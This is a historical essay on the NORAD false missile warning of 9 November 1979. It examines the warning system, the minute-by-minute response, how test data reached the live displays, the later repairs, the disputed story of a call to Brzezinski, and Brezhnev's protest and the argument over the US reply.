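# The NORAD False Alarm of 9 November 1979

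## The warning system and the events of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the warning displays of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack on North America. NORAD was the US-Canadian command that assessed missile warnings, from a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. No missile was in flight. A recorded test scenario simulating a Soviet attack had got onto the live displays, and the same picture reached other US command posts almost at once. Fighters and the aircraft from which the president could have directed a nuclear war took off. Officers judged the warning false within six to eight minutes. The press reported the incident within days, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter, and writers on nuclear risk have cited it ever since as an example of how a war might start by mistake.

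### From sensor to command post

The best public description of the system is in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators on false warnings that a faulty chip produced in June 1980. It begins by describing how a warning travelled.

Infrared satellites gave the first warning by detecting the heat of a burning missile motor shortly after launch, and the system compared that signature with those of Soviet missiles seen before. Ground radars then detected the missile, and its type determined which radar did so first. A radar system called PAVE PAWS watched for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) off the east and west coasts, while two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would detect land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) several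 minutes later, and another radar would detect them again near the end of their flight.

The designers wanted two kinds of sensor because each is prone to different errors. Hart and Goldwater noted that events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much like a missile launch in infrared, and that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss nothing. Radar tracks solid objects instead, but it can also give false warnings. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. A single natural cause is unlikely to trigger both kinds of sensor at once, so officers could check an ambiguous infrared signal against the radars.

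The satellites and PAVE PAWS sent their data directly to all four main command posts. These were NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon; and the NMCC's alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. All the other sensors reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and passed the results to the other three posts. NORAD also sent out its own analysis of any SLBM attack. A duty officer at SAC therefore had two separate displays of such an attack, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD, and could compare them.

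(Hart and Goldwater were describing the system as it stood in 1980. In October 1979 an older radar at Mount Hebo was still watching for SLBMs, so the direct radar feeds may have been thinner that November.)

If a false picture arose inside NORAD's computers, the other posts would receive copies of it, so their agreement with NORAD would not confirm that the picture was accurate. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, observed that the November warning did not look like a local glitch because it was also appearing outside NORAD. It must have seemed that way to the operators, but only the direct feeds could show whether the attack was real.

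All of this had to happen fast, because an ICBM needed only about 30 minutes from launch to impact. Hart and Goldwater said only that the time could be short for SLBMs. According to the National Security Archive's history of the sensors, the satellites could provide 25 to 30 minutes of warning, the early-warning radars about 15, and the older coastal radars only three to seven minutes for a missile fired from a submarine. Submarine missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, leaving the United States dependent on the aircraft that had taken off in time, so some were supposed to take off before anyone was certain of an attack.

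### The three levels of conference

When the data suggested a threat, or were merely ambiguous, the four posts opened a conference call. There were three levels.

Duty officers handled the lowest level of conference, the missile display conference. According to *Defensive Watch*, published some years later in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director spoke at once to the sensor sites while the NMCC brought the command posts onto the line, and the director then told everyone whether the launch threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979, or about four a day, and a further 78 on detections that might have threatened the continent. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that Soviet test missiles generally flew in harmless directions and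 that duty officers dismissed them quickly. A few incidents lasted long enough for SAC to take precautions such as alerting crews.

If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, the next step was a threat assessment conference. It brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order first steps to help forces survive an attack. The third level, the missile attack conference, added the president. Nobody had convened one by October 1980, when Hart and Goldwater reported.

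Four threat assessment conferences are listed for 1979 and 1980. The first was on 3 October 1979, when the Mount Hebo radar mistook a decaying rocket body in low orbit for a missile. The second was for the 9 November alarm, which began inside NORAD's own equipment. The third came in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four SLBMs from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise and one appeared to be on an unusual track. The last followed the failure of a chip in NORAD's equipment on 3 June 1980.

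The October case shows how loosely officers could follow the procedure. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on that call and described it the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The NMCC rang him at 4 a.m. A west coast radar was reporting, with high confidence, an SLBM that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Technically, he wrote, the duty officer should have opened a different call, NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the secretary of defense Harold Brown, and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered doing so. Odom's wording implies that the chairman was not on the line, although Hart and Goldwater named him as the sort of person a threat assessment conference would include. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone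 Call* (2022) adds that Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes."

### The morning, minute by minute

Brown explained the November alarm in a top-secret memo to Carter. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded it on 21 November, commenting that it added very little to what Brzezinski had already told the president. According to a note in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the memo "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened. The memo is still the most detailed official account of the sequence of events. The other main source is a cable to US allies, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979).

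The hour of the alarm is hard to establish. UPI (2019) reported that the missiles appeared on the screens at 3 a.m., and the National Security Archive (2012), following a memoir by the former defense secretary Robert Gates, also placed the event in the middle of the night. Brown's memo, the State Department's cable, and Hart and Goldwater's entry for the day give no clock time. The middle of the night fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 much better, since Hart and Goldwater timed its first false indication at 2:26 a.m. Eastern Daylight Time. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball 2019), revised in March 2020 to include newly declassified documents, assigns the well-known 3 a.m. call to Brzezinski to that June night. So 3 a.m. is probably wrong for November, but these accounts do not give a firm local time to replace it.

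The minute-by-minute timing is better supported. Most of the following chronology comes from Brown. The three- and eight-minute times come from a short note by the Air Force Historical Foundation, and the account of the fighters' recall comes from the State Department.

| Time from the first alarm | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | NORAD's displays show a mass missile raid. The system automatically sends the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff cannot tell at once that it is false, and they begin to alert forces and verify the data. |
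| Under 1 minute | Officers at SAC and the NMCC notice anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. |
| About 1 minute | Inconsistencies begin to emerge at NORAD too. |
| About 3 minutes | The test data stop reaching the live system. |
| Not timed | The NMCC's deputy director for operations convenes a threat assessment conference. Fighters and the airborne command post take off. |
| Under 6 minutes | Officers conclusively judge the warning false, and see no need for a missile attack conference. |
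| 8 minutes | NORAD gives its assessment that no attack is under way. |
| A few minutes after takeoff | The fighters receive orders to return. |

A test set off the false alarm. According to the U.S. Space Force, technicians had scheduled a trial of new warning software, with a simulated third world war running on an off-line backup system. Four months later, it was still unclear how the simulation had reached the live displays, and NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his investigators could not reproduce the failure.

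Brown and the State Department both said that it took less than six minutes to identify the warning as false, while the Air Force Historical Foundation says that eight minutes passed before NORAD gave its assessment. These figures may well describe different moments. Brown timed how long the people on the conference took to reject the threat, while the Foundation timed NORAD's formal statement of its "assessed confidence". Brzezinski (1978) had used this standard warning term in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, telling Carter that the commander's assessed confidence had been "no" in all seven false alarms since 1960. A gap of about two minutes between rejecting the threat and formally declaring the assessment would be unremarkable. The starting points may also differ, because Brown counted from the first alarm and the Foundation from the appearance of the test data. This explanation is an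 inference, however, and the Foundation's note contains an error, dating the 1983 film *WarGames* to 1980.

The same phrase may explain a puzzling subtitle that the National Security Archive gave a collection of documents in 2020. According to the subtitle, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an "Attack Was Underway". Taken literally, this would mean NORAD confirmed a Soviet attack two minutes after everyone else had dismissed it. Nothing else supports that reading, and Brown and the State Department both contradict it. The Foundation also gives eight minutes, but with the opposite conclusion. Most likely, NORAD expressed "no" confidence in the original record that an attack was under way, and the subtitle omitted the "no".

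### How many missiles the displays showed

Brown told Carter that NORAD's display showed over 200 incoming submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The Archive gave a figure of 1,400 ballistic missiles in its 2020 subtitle and mentioned reports of "over a thousand" in its 2022 announcement.

These numbers can be reconciled. Brown gave the figure of 200 in a sentence about radars that were working normally and had detected no SLBM activity, so he had no reason to mention ICBMs there. If the 1,400 covers every type, the scenario would have contained about 1,200 ICBMs along with the submarine missiles. However, Travaglini (2023), in the references to a set of conference slides, cites the same Archive collection with "ICBMS" where the subtitle now has "Ballistic Missiles", which would put the total above 1,600. Either the Archive changed its subtitle or someone copied it wrongly. Under either version,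 the simulated attack involved well over a thousand missiles, and Brown's 200 is best read as the submarine part of it. The figure of 2,200 in many retellings comes from the story of the call to Brzezinski, and Brown's memo does not support it.

### Which forces moved

NORAD alerted its interceptor force, and ten F-106 fighters took off, by the National Security Archive's count. The State Department told allies only that "a small number" had taken off, that none carried nuclear weapons, and that the alert had gone out before the warning was known to be false. A figure of twelve also circulates. It may come from Marshall Shulman, an adviser to the secretary of state, who asked in a State Department (1979) note whether Washington would not worry about a similar Soviet false alert and "the scrambling of a dozen planes." Ten is the better number, because Shulman was making a comparison rather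 than counting the planes.

The president's airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747 officially called the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, took off from Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington. Neither Carter nor Brown was on board. Brown listed both launches among the problems to correct and told Carter that the Pentagon was reviewing the procedures for launching air defence and command aircraft.

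Many accounts describe a larger military response. Kimball, for example, wrote that "U.S. bomber and missile forces went on full alert". But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any US nuclear forces. The State Department likewise assured allies in its cable that no strategic nuclear unit had taken any step toward a higher alert.

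Those two denials are weaker evidence than they seem. Pentagon and Joint Chiefs officials cleared the cable, so it is hardly independent of Brown, and its purpose was to calm allied governments a few weeks before NATO was to decide on new missiles in Europe. There is also some circumstantial evidence against the denials. Hart and Goldwater found that, until the June 1980 failures, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force on *any* indication of missile attack. From those instructions alone, one would expect SAC's crews to have run to their aircraft in November.

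Even so, Brown's denial is the stronger evidence. It was specific, and he made it in a secret memo to a president who could have checked it. It also fits his account of the timing, since officers at SAC had seen within a minute that the sensors did not support NORAD's picture. In his complaint, which Vance (1979) passed to Carter, Brezhnev mentioned "appropriate means" going on alert, but he was relying on reports of the incident and did not name any force.

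The political scientist Scott Sagan, who wrote *The Limits of Safety*, the best-known critical study of such incidents, does not appear to contradict Brown. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argues that in a time of serious tension with Moscow, officials might have been jumpier and "launched bomber aircraft or worse." This implies that they launched no bombers that day.

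The mistake probably comes from confusing this alarm with those of June 1980, when SAC sent crews to their bombers and had them start engines on both the 3rd and the 6th. The National Security Archive's 2012 introduction mentions alert actions by bomber and missile forces in a sentence covering both years, but its account of November mentions only the fighters and the airborne command post. A few SAC crews may have reacted for a minute or two without an order recorded in Brown's memo, but the official record contradicts the claim of a full alert of the bombers and missiles.

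According to some accounts, controllers also ordered civil aircraft to land. Neither Brown's memo nor the State Department's cable mentions civil aviation. The omission is only weak evidence against the claim, because Brown was writing about military forces and the State Department was trying to reassure. But an order to clear the skies over North America would have involved hundreds of airline crews and many passengers, and it would have been very hard to leave out of the explanations that followed. The claim should be treated as unconfirmed.

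## How simulated data reached the live displays and how it was recognised

According to official documents, the simulated data reached NORAD's live displays from a planned test of 427M, the computer system that processed NORAD's warning data. NORAD's investigators spent four months investigating but never established exactly what had failed, and nobody could later reproduce the route the data took. The best-known account, in which someone loaded the wrong tape, is probably mistaken.

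### The tape and the test

Accounts of the wrong-tape story differ in their details. UPI (2019) blamed a lieutenant colonel who had access to the wrong machine and fed it a war-games tape. According to the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, a technician loaded a training tape. Air & Space Forces Magazine described a test disk instead. All three treat the loading as the mistake. The National Security Archive traced the story to press reports based on Pentagon briefings and called it a distortion, because the simulation was software that was testing the 427M computers at the time.

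There was a tape, however. The Pentagon's first public statement, issued the same day, survives in letters that Britain's Ministry of Defence (1979) sent to Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher's office. It said that at 10:50 a.m. Eastern time NORAD's computer received a test tape simulating a missile attack "as part of a computer test", and that a "possible mechanical malfunction" then sent it to other commands. The Pentagon was thus describing a tape that was loaded deliberately but transmitted by accident.

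The statement also says the tape was loaded at 8:50 a.m. Colorado time, while Brown's memo gives no time of day. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* likewise puts the alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The British alarm indicators lit up at 16:08, which is 11:08 Eastern time, 18 minutes after the loading. If both times are right, the tape was loaded for a while before its data reached the live displays, which would fit a test that went wrong better than a tape put into the wrong machine. But the ministry's letter misdates the alarm to October, so its clock time may be no more reliable. Either way, the alarm came in mid-morning, not at 3 a.m.

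Other official accounts broadly agree. The State Department told allies that NORAD had mistakenly sent out part of a recorded test scenario. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the simulated data entered the NORAD Computer System, the part of 427M that processed and displayed missile warnings.

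In a much later article, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, the military public affairs writer Smith wrote that the plan was to run the scenario on an off-line backup system, but the testers ran it on the operational one. That would make the cause a simple human error. But Smith also wrote that command centres notified the president and that the United States began preparing its nuclear forces, and the documents from 1979 contradict both claims. His account of the cause therefore needs support from other sources.

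NORAD convened an Operations Review Board, which worked much like an aircraft accident board, and General James Hartinger (1980) sent its report to the Air Force chief of staff in March 1980. He described a failure in a device called the Message Generator Recorder. The board ran its last test on 14 February, but neither that test nor the earlier ones reproduced the precise way the device had failed. Hartinger reported this and, in the same letter, left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Later accounts, including UPI's, mention only the failure to replicate.

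Failing to reproduce a fault does little to show whether a person or a machine caused the false alarm. An intermittent fault might not recur under test, and neither would a wrong setting that nobody had written down. GAO attributed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 partly to procedural errors, and in testimony a few years later GAO (1985) blamed "lax test procedures" along with a faulty chip. Loose procedures would explain how a human mistake or a machine fault during a test could reach the live displays, but not which of the two occurred.

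### Why tests ran on the live system

427M was in service before it was finished. *Cheyenne Mountain System Acquisitions* (Conoley, 1990) is the fullest history of the programme. Its author was an Air Force officer who had worked with the mountain's computers since 1972 and was a junior member of the team that investigated the false warnings. According to this history, NORAD's first computers there became operational in 1966, and planners soon expected them to fall short within a decade. 427M, the replacement, had separate parts for communications, for missile warning and command, and for tracking objects in space. Its designers hoped to replace eleven mainframes with two, but later had to add a third. Even so, GAO counted 84 computers in the system by 1981, presumably including many small machines for displays and communications, and over 10 million software instructions.

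In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided that NORAD's main computers would be the standard Honeywell machines of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, the network that linked US command posts. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), NORAD concluded that these would be inadequate for its mission. Conoley described them as business-oriented computers. Their standard software could not easily keep pace with incoming sensor data, so programmers had to write more complex software to get the responses NORAD needed. GAO put the cost at nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of NORAD's software resources. It also found that NORAD had postponed 49 missile-warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity.

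Nobody was in charge of the whole programme. Eight contractors dealt with four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The programme office was in Massachusetts, and NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for it to move to Colorado Springs. When programme management did move in 1975, contract management stayed behind. According to Conoley, two of the contractors, Ford and the System Development Corporation, had each hired the other as a subcontractor, and government auditors saw opportunities for them to overcharge and to blame each other for delays. An independent review in 1977 recommended a single contracting manager, but the Massachusetts office rejected the idea.

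The same review group recognised that 427M could not meet its overambitious specification. It proposed that the Air Force declare the system operational once it could do as much as the old one. 427M reached that lower standard in September 1979, about two months before the false alarm. Its official initial operational capability had originally been due in 1976, but in May 1981 GAO reported that the date had slipped five years, to November 1981. In the meantime, 427M had to provide warning of a Soviet attack while its developers were still testing it.

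Senator Gary Hart visited NORAD after the alarm and asked why development testing was allowed on 427M. According to the National Security Archive, his briefers replied that NORAD had previously recommended an auxiliary computer as an "isolated" means of testing, but the request had failed for "lack of funds". Travaglini dates what may be the same request to 1974, and adds that the development work went ahead in a partitioned section of the 427M network. If so, that explains why Brown's memo mentions a "test computer" even though NORAD never got the isolated one it wanted. Staff could connect the test computer they did have to the live system.

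Conoley found that the managers of the original computers had already recommended a separate place to test in May 1966. They wanted it close to the users but under the developers' control, so that nobody would start using it for operations.

It is harder to judge how far these problems caused the November alarm. GAO blamed the delays on the split management and the mandated computers, but it attributed the false warnings to faulty procedures and software, and found no evidence that the rules for buying computers had caused them. One can reasonably infer that the delays contributed by leaving an unfinished system in service. The refusal to fund a separate test facility looks worse in hindsight, because the Air Force's inspector general estimated that 427M went $80 million to $100 million over budget, at least five times what the facility eventually cost.

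### Why the false picture was convincing

To test the warning software well, the scenario had to resemble what the sensors would send in a real war. Smith described hundreds of artificial launch messages, some appearing to come from radars and others from satellites. Officers normally checked one kind of sensor against the other. If Smith is right about this, someone looking only at NORAD's display would have seen the two kinds agree.

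The simulated attack also made military sense, because it was aimed at what a Soviet planner would have wanted to destroy first. PBS described it as a strike on the US command system and nuclear forces, and Wright listed the targets as command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. By comparison, the faulty chip of June 1980 produced numbers that changed at random and differed between command posts.

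Nobody had to approve the warning before it left Cheyenne Mountain, because the system was designed to transmit automatically. NORAD's staff also could not see what the other command posts were receiving. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages only after the failures of June 1980, and GAO reported that from then on the commander released all outgoing warnings. PBS reports that the underground launch control centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning in November 1979. This does not necessarily contradict Brown's assurance that no nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert, since the centres could have received the warning without acting on it.

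Several command posts therefore showed the same attack at the same moment, because they were all using NORAD's data. Their agreement could rule out a fault in one post's screens, but not a fault in NORAD's computers.

### How officers recognised the error

SAC and the NMCC also received data directly from the sensors. Brown credited these feeds with letting officers at both posts notice anomalies within sixty seconds, probably while the false data were still arriving.

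Brown gave two examples. The infrared satellites and their transmission links were working normally but provided nothing to corroborate the launches on NORAD's display. The radars were also working and had detected none of the submarine missiles shown there. Officers could treat the lack of detections as evidence against an attack only if they trusted the sensors, because a broken sensor would also have detected nothing.

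Some corroboration comes from Britain, where Thatcher asked how officers could tell so quickly that the warning was suspect. The alarm had registered at the Ministry of Defence, at the headquarters of the air force's Strike Command and of the fleet, and at Fylingdales, the British station in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. The Ministry of Defence explained that Fylingdales was in constant voice contact with NORAD. Its staff saw no attack on their own displays. They also knew that NORAD had just been running an exercise in which the displays changed frequently, which gave them another reason to doubt the warning. They kept checking their own equipment, and within a minute of the original warning NORAD indicated that it was false. The system's stations in Alaska and Greenland had seen nothing either. The air force had ordered the crews of Phantom fighters on ten-minute standby to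 cockpit readiness, but the explanation arrived before they had climbed in.

(The British papers also correct the usual description of the US and Canadian fighters as ten F-106s. Only four were F-106s, from Oregon and Michigan. The other six flew from British Columbia, and the papers appear to list them as F-111s, probably a slip for Canada's F-101s.)

This evidence is useful because Brown had an interest in showing that the warning system had coped. The ministry got much of its information about events in America from the Pentagon, but it observed the clear screens at Fylingdales itself. Those screens alone would not have been conclusive, because radars of that type detect an ICBM several minutes after the satellites do. An empty screen in the first minute might have meant only that the missiles had not yet come into view. The satellites should have detected any launches almost at once,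 so the fact that they detected none was stronger evidence.

NORAD's briefers later told Hart that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. Although NORAD suspected an error within a minute, fighters and the airborne command post still took off as a precaution, and the conference took several more minutes to reach a firm conclusion.

The system's design allowed officers to catch the mistake, because SAC and the NMCC had sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. No computer rejected the simulated attack, and the automatic part of the system spread it. Officers alerted forces, convened the threat assessment conference and then rejected the threat. They used their judgment well, but they also had independent data on which to base it. Without the direct feeds, the duty officer at SAC would have had very little time to assess the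 threat using only NORAD's data and a telephone.

### The repairs

The first fix, as Brown described it to Carter, was a rule that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. Brown said this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence.

He was too confident. Memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) show that test data passed as real twice the following March. On 5 March, technicians were testing a PAVE PAWS radar on the west coast that had not yet entered service. Two simulations went as planned, but in the next one the radar's computer mistook a simulated target for a real one and reported it to NORAD. The test on 6 March involved 427M and a warning satellite. All participants had received 72 hours' notice and shared an open voice line, and lights in NORAD's command centre showed that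 a test was in progress. But a switch at the satellite's ground station in Australia was in the wrong position, and the test data went out as real.

Officers recognised both errors immediately. Each led to a missile display conference, the lowest of the three levels, and no forces reacted. Officials gave different accounts of who was at fault. A draft memo by the Joint Staff said the operator in Australia had set the switch wrongly, while the Pentagon's research chief, William Perry, wrote that an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, had caused the station to receive the wrong order.

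Test data still entered the warning system on 6 March, but the precautions had made sure that people knew a test was under way. This was an improvement, though not the one Brown had promised. The March errors also began at the sensor end. In November, sensor data had served as a check on NORAD's computers, and a satellite station that sends simulated launches as real could compromise part of that check.

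The larger repair was an off-line test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain, which Hartinger wanted so that work on 427M could continue without affecting the operational system. When he wrote in March 1980, it was still among the major actions outstanding. With the need now recognised at a high level, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two, according to Hart and Goldwater. The facility cost $16 million and began operating on 29 September 1980, with full operation due in March 1981. GAO described it as a functional equivalent of the system in the mountain, built with leased Honeywell computers and some equipment from Ford. The facility was in Colorado Springs and had no physical or electrical connection to the live system, so developers could test new software under heavy load without any risk of sending a warning.

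Exercises and some tests still had to involve the real sensors and command posts. The Air Force set up a test-control unit for these in 1980. Smith credits the unit with about 150 test and exercise configurations a year and no accidents. That record comes from an article promoting the unit's work and covers only the tests the unit oversaw.

GAO concluded that a false alert like November's should not happen again, because developers no longer tested on the live 427M. That is a fair claim about simulated data crossing from software development into NORAD's operational computers. But the test facility did not protect against a sensor site sending test data as real, or against a component failing inside the live system, as a chip did in June 1980 while the facility was still unfinished.

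## Who was told in Washington, and the Soviet protest

Nobody told President Carter about the alarm while it was happening. The officers on the threat assessment conference rejected the warning before they saw any need to involve him. Brzezinski sent him an explanation the following week, after newspapers had printed the story on 11 November. He later forwarded a longer memo from Brown. According to the Office of the Historian, Carter wrote on the memo that this "was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately."

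Senator Hart also asked NORAD why neither the president nor the secretary of defense had been informed. His briefers answered that almost from the start they had thought the warning was probably false. After the false warning of 3 October, Odom had given Brzezinski a fuller argument for waiting. The White House switchboard could have put Brzezinski and Carter on the line instantly, he said, but they would have had only uncertain data "on which no confident decision could have been made."

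In the best-known story about the alarm, one of Carter's closest advisers knew about it within minutes and came close to recommending nuclear retaliation.

### The 3 a.m. call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff under Carter and later ran the CIA, told the story in his 1996 memoir *From the Shadows*. He said he heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive quoted the passage in 2012.

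According to Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom that he would wait for a second call confirming the launch and the targets, and asked him to check that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and said that there were 2,200 missiles, an all-out attack. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates explained that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer system by mistake.

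Gates does not date the 3 a.m. call that got Brzezinski out of bed. His remark about exercise tapes suggests 9 November 1979, and the Archive assigned the call to that night, but the alarm that day came at about 11 a.m. in Washington. Either the hour or the date of the call is therefore wrong.

Two other dates can be ruled out fairly easily. Odom did receive a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, but it concerned a single missile, and his memo later that day shows that he had not involved Brzezinski. (Hart and Goldwater later blamed a decaying rocket body for that warning, but Odom (1979) wrote two days after the event, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, that further investigation had made a decaying space object look less probable.) The March 1980 conference began at 9:32 p.m., according to Odom (1980) in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, and concerned a real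 Soviet launch from the Kuril Islands.

The false warning of 3 June 1980 fits much better. It began at 2:26 a.m., which is close enough to three o'clock for a story told from memory. The number of missiles jumped from a few to many, as it does in Gates's account. SAC sent its crews to their bombers that night, which would explain Brzezinski's question about the planes. There was also a conference call that Odom could have heard about. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written three days later, refers to the threat assessment conference "in the early morning of June 3."

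The writer Eric Schlosser, in an article excerpted by Chorus.fm's *World War Three, by Mistake*, gave the first missile count as 220 rather than 250 and blamed the failed chip of June 1980. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos in messages that normally reported zero missiles. Both 220 and 2,200 consist only of twos and zeros, which further suggests that the June fault produced them. This evidence is only suggestive, because Gates's 250 does not fit the pattern and the Archive described the corrupted figure as having three digits, whereas 2,200 has four.

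The title page of the Archive's 2020 collection quotes Odom on the conference of 3 June: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The remark shows that he was on the call, but not that he phoned Brzezinski. If he was writing to Brzezinski, as he usually was in such notes, it counts slightly against the story that he phoned him three times that night, because Brzezinski would then hardly have needed to be told that Odom had listened in.

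The other White House papers on the June alarm do not mention a call either. On 5 June Brzezinski's note to the Pentagon recorded that Carter had seen a fact sheet on the incident that morning and had asked two questions. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski then answered one of them, whether the two computer systems were connected. He wrote that the mysteries of the incident had "sufficiently disturbed Defense" for it to begin a major review. He did not mention being disturbed himself, or being a minute away from recommending a nuclear strike. He may well have told Carter that in person, and a short memo covering a Pentagon paper was not the place to recount it in detail, but one might still have expected some trace of it.

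Later writers have added to the confusion. An early version of Kimball's article, preserved as Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), dated the call to Brzezinski to 9 November. Kimball later changed the date to 3 June 1980 but still blamed simulation software, which had caused the November alarm. Gates may have made a similar mistake by adding the November tapes to a story about the June chip failure. He would have had the November incident in mind, since one of the draft replies to Brezhnev that circulated that month was known in the White House as "the Gates' version".

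Gates's account is second-hand, and he published it about sixteen years after the events. The best evidence would be something Brzezinski wrote at the time. According to The Bulwark's *The Coldest Cold Warrior*, Edward Luce's 2025 biography *Zbig* is the first to draw on Brzezinski's personal papers, including a private diary. A diary entry for either date could settle when the telephone rang, and perhaps whether it rang three times.

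The lack of such an entry makes it reasonably certain that Brzezinski did not get a 3 a.m. call about the alarm of 9 November. If he got the call at all, 3 June 1980 is by far the most likely night, because Odom was following the conference then and a quick call to his superior would have been natural. The more dramatic details, such as the one-minute margin and Brzezinski's decision to let his wife sleep, depend on his recollection as Gates reported it.

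In November 1979 the *New York Times* reported, citing its sources, that officials had thought the warning "insufficiently urgent to warrant notifying top Government or military officials." The Archive called this misleading in 2012 because it believed that someone had telephoned Brzezinski about the November alarm. If the call came in June 1980 instead, that objection no longer holds, and the newspaper was probably right, at least about the civilian leaders. Moscow was relying on reports like this one when it protested.

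### Brezhnev's message

The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked to see Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and handed him an "oral" message from Brezhnev to Carter, which in diplomacy means one without the standing of a formal letter. Vance (1979) reported the visit that evening in *Memorandum for the President*, as the sixth item in a list that began with the American hostages in Iran. The memorandum is dated 13 November and describes the visit as taking place "today". The State Department later gave its allies the same date. The Office of the Historian and the National Security Archive both give 14 November, most likely because the department cabled the text to its embassy in Moscow that day.

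Brezhnev (1979), in *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, said he had heard that American systems had signalled a nuclear missile attack through "some erroneous actions", and that "appropriate means" had gone on alert. He wrote that this would make any leader responsible for his country's policy extremely anxious. He was willing to accept that the error was unforeseen, but he called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it.

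Brezhnev thought it made matters worse that, according to reports, nobody had informed Carter, the secretary of defense or "any other responsible officials". He warned that the world could be "on the brink of a precipice" while the president and his colleagues knew nothing about it. Some writers credit Brezhnev's phrase to Vance, presumably because the message was attached to Vance's report.

The message closed by demanding that errors in such matters be excluded completely, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". It also criticized the Americans for blaming a computer, saying that people had made the decisions in the end.

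Brezhnev attributed his account to reports throughout and did not claim that Soviet satellites or radars had seen American aircraft take off. The Archive considered it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything before newspapers reported the incident. Vance promised Dobrynin an answer later. George Vest, the assistant secretary for European affairs, walked the ambassador out and told him that Washington was still reviewing the incident but had a number of mechanisms to keep its forces from being mistakenly deployed.

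### The dispute over the reply

Carter's officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev meant what he wrote. NATO ministers were to decide in mid-December whether to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Moscow was trying to prevent the deployment. On 15 November the Soviet news agency TASS published comments on the NORAD malfunction that took the same position as the secret message.

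Odom wrote in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* that this confirmed his suspicion, based on the message's tone, that it was the start of a propaganda campaign and "not a serious communication". He thought the campaign was designed to exploit what the Soviets believed about Carter's attitude to nuclear weapons. He expected Soviet operatives to try to get anti-nuclear groups into the streets, and he feared that public pressure would force a major investigation. He had drafted a sharp reply and wanted to send it before the campaign grew. Robert Komer, the Pentagon's policy chief, and his staff thought Gates's version was much too soft and were trying to toughen it.

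A Pentagon draft of 16 November became the basis of the eventual reply. In it, the Pentagon called Brezhnev's assertions "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control and that raising the matter in this way did not serve peace or strategic stability. Senior State Department officials also disliked Brezhnev's tone, but they wanted to take time to consider the merits of his case. They worried that a cavalier answer would unsettle the allies whose votes Washington needed in December.

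Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, had approved the department's paper and then had second thoughts. In a State Department memo of 16 November he wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare, and that "there is a complacency about handling them that disturbs me." He thought it "not very sensible" to look for hidden political purposes behind the Soviet question, since Americans would worry about a similar false alert on the Soviet side. He had also noticed that the procedures did not provide for notifying the secretary of state even in an all-out attack. He called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff" and asked why it had to be "so gratuitously snotty".

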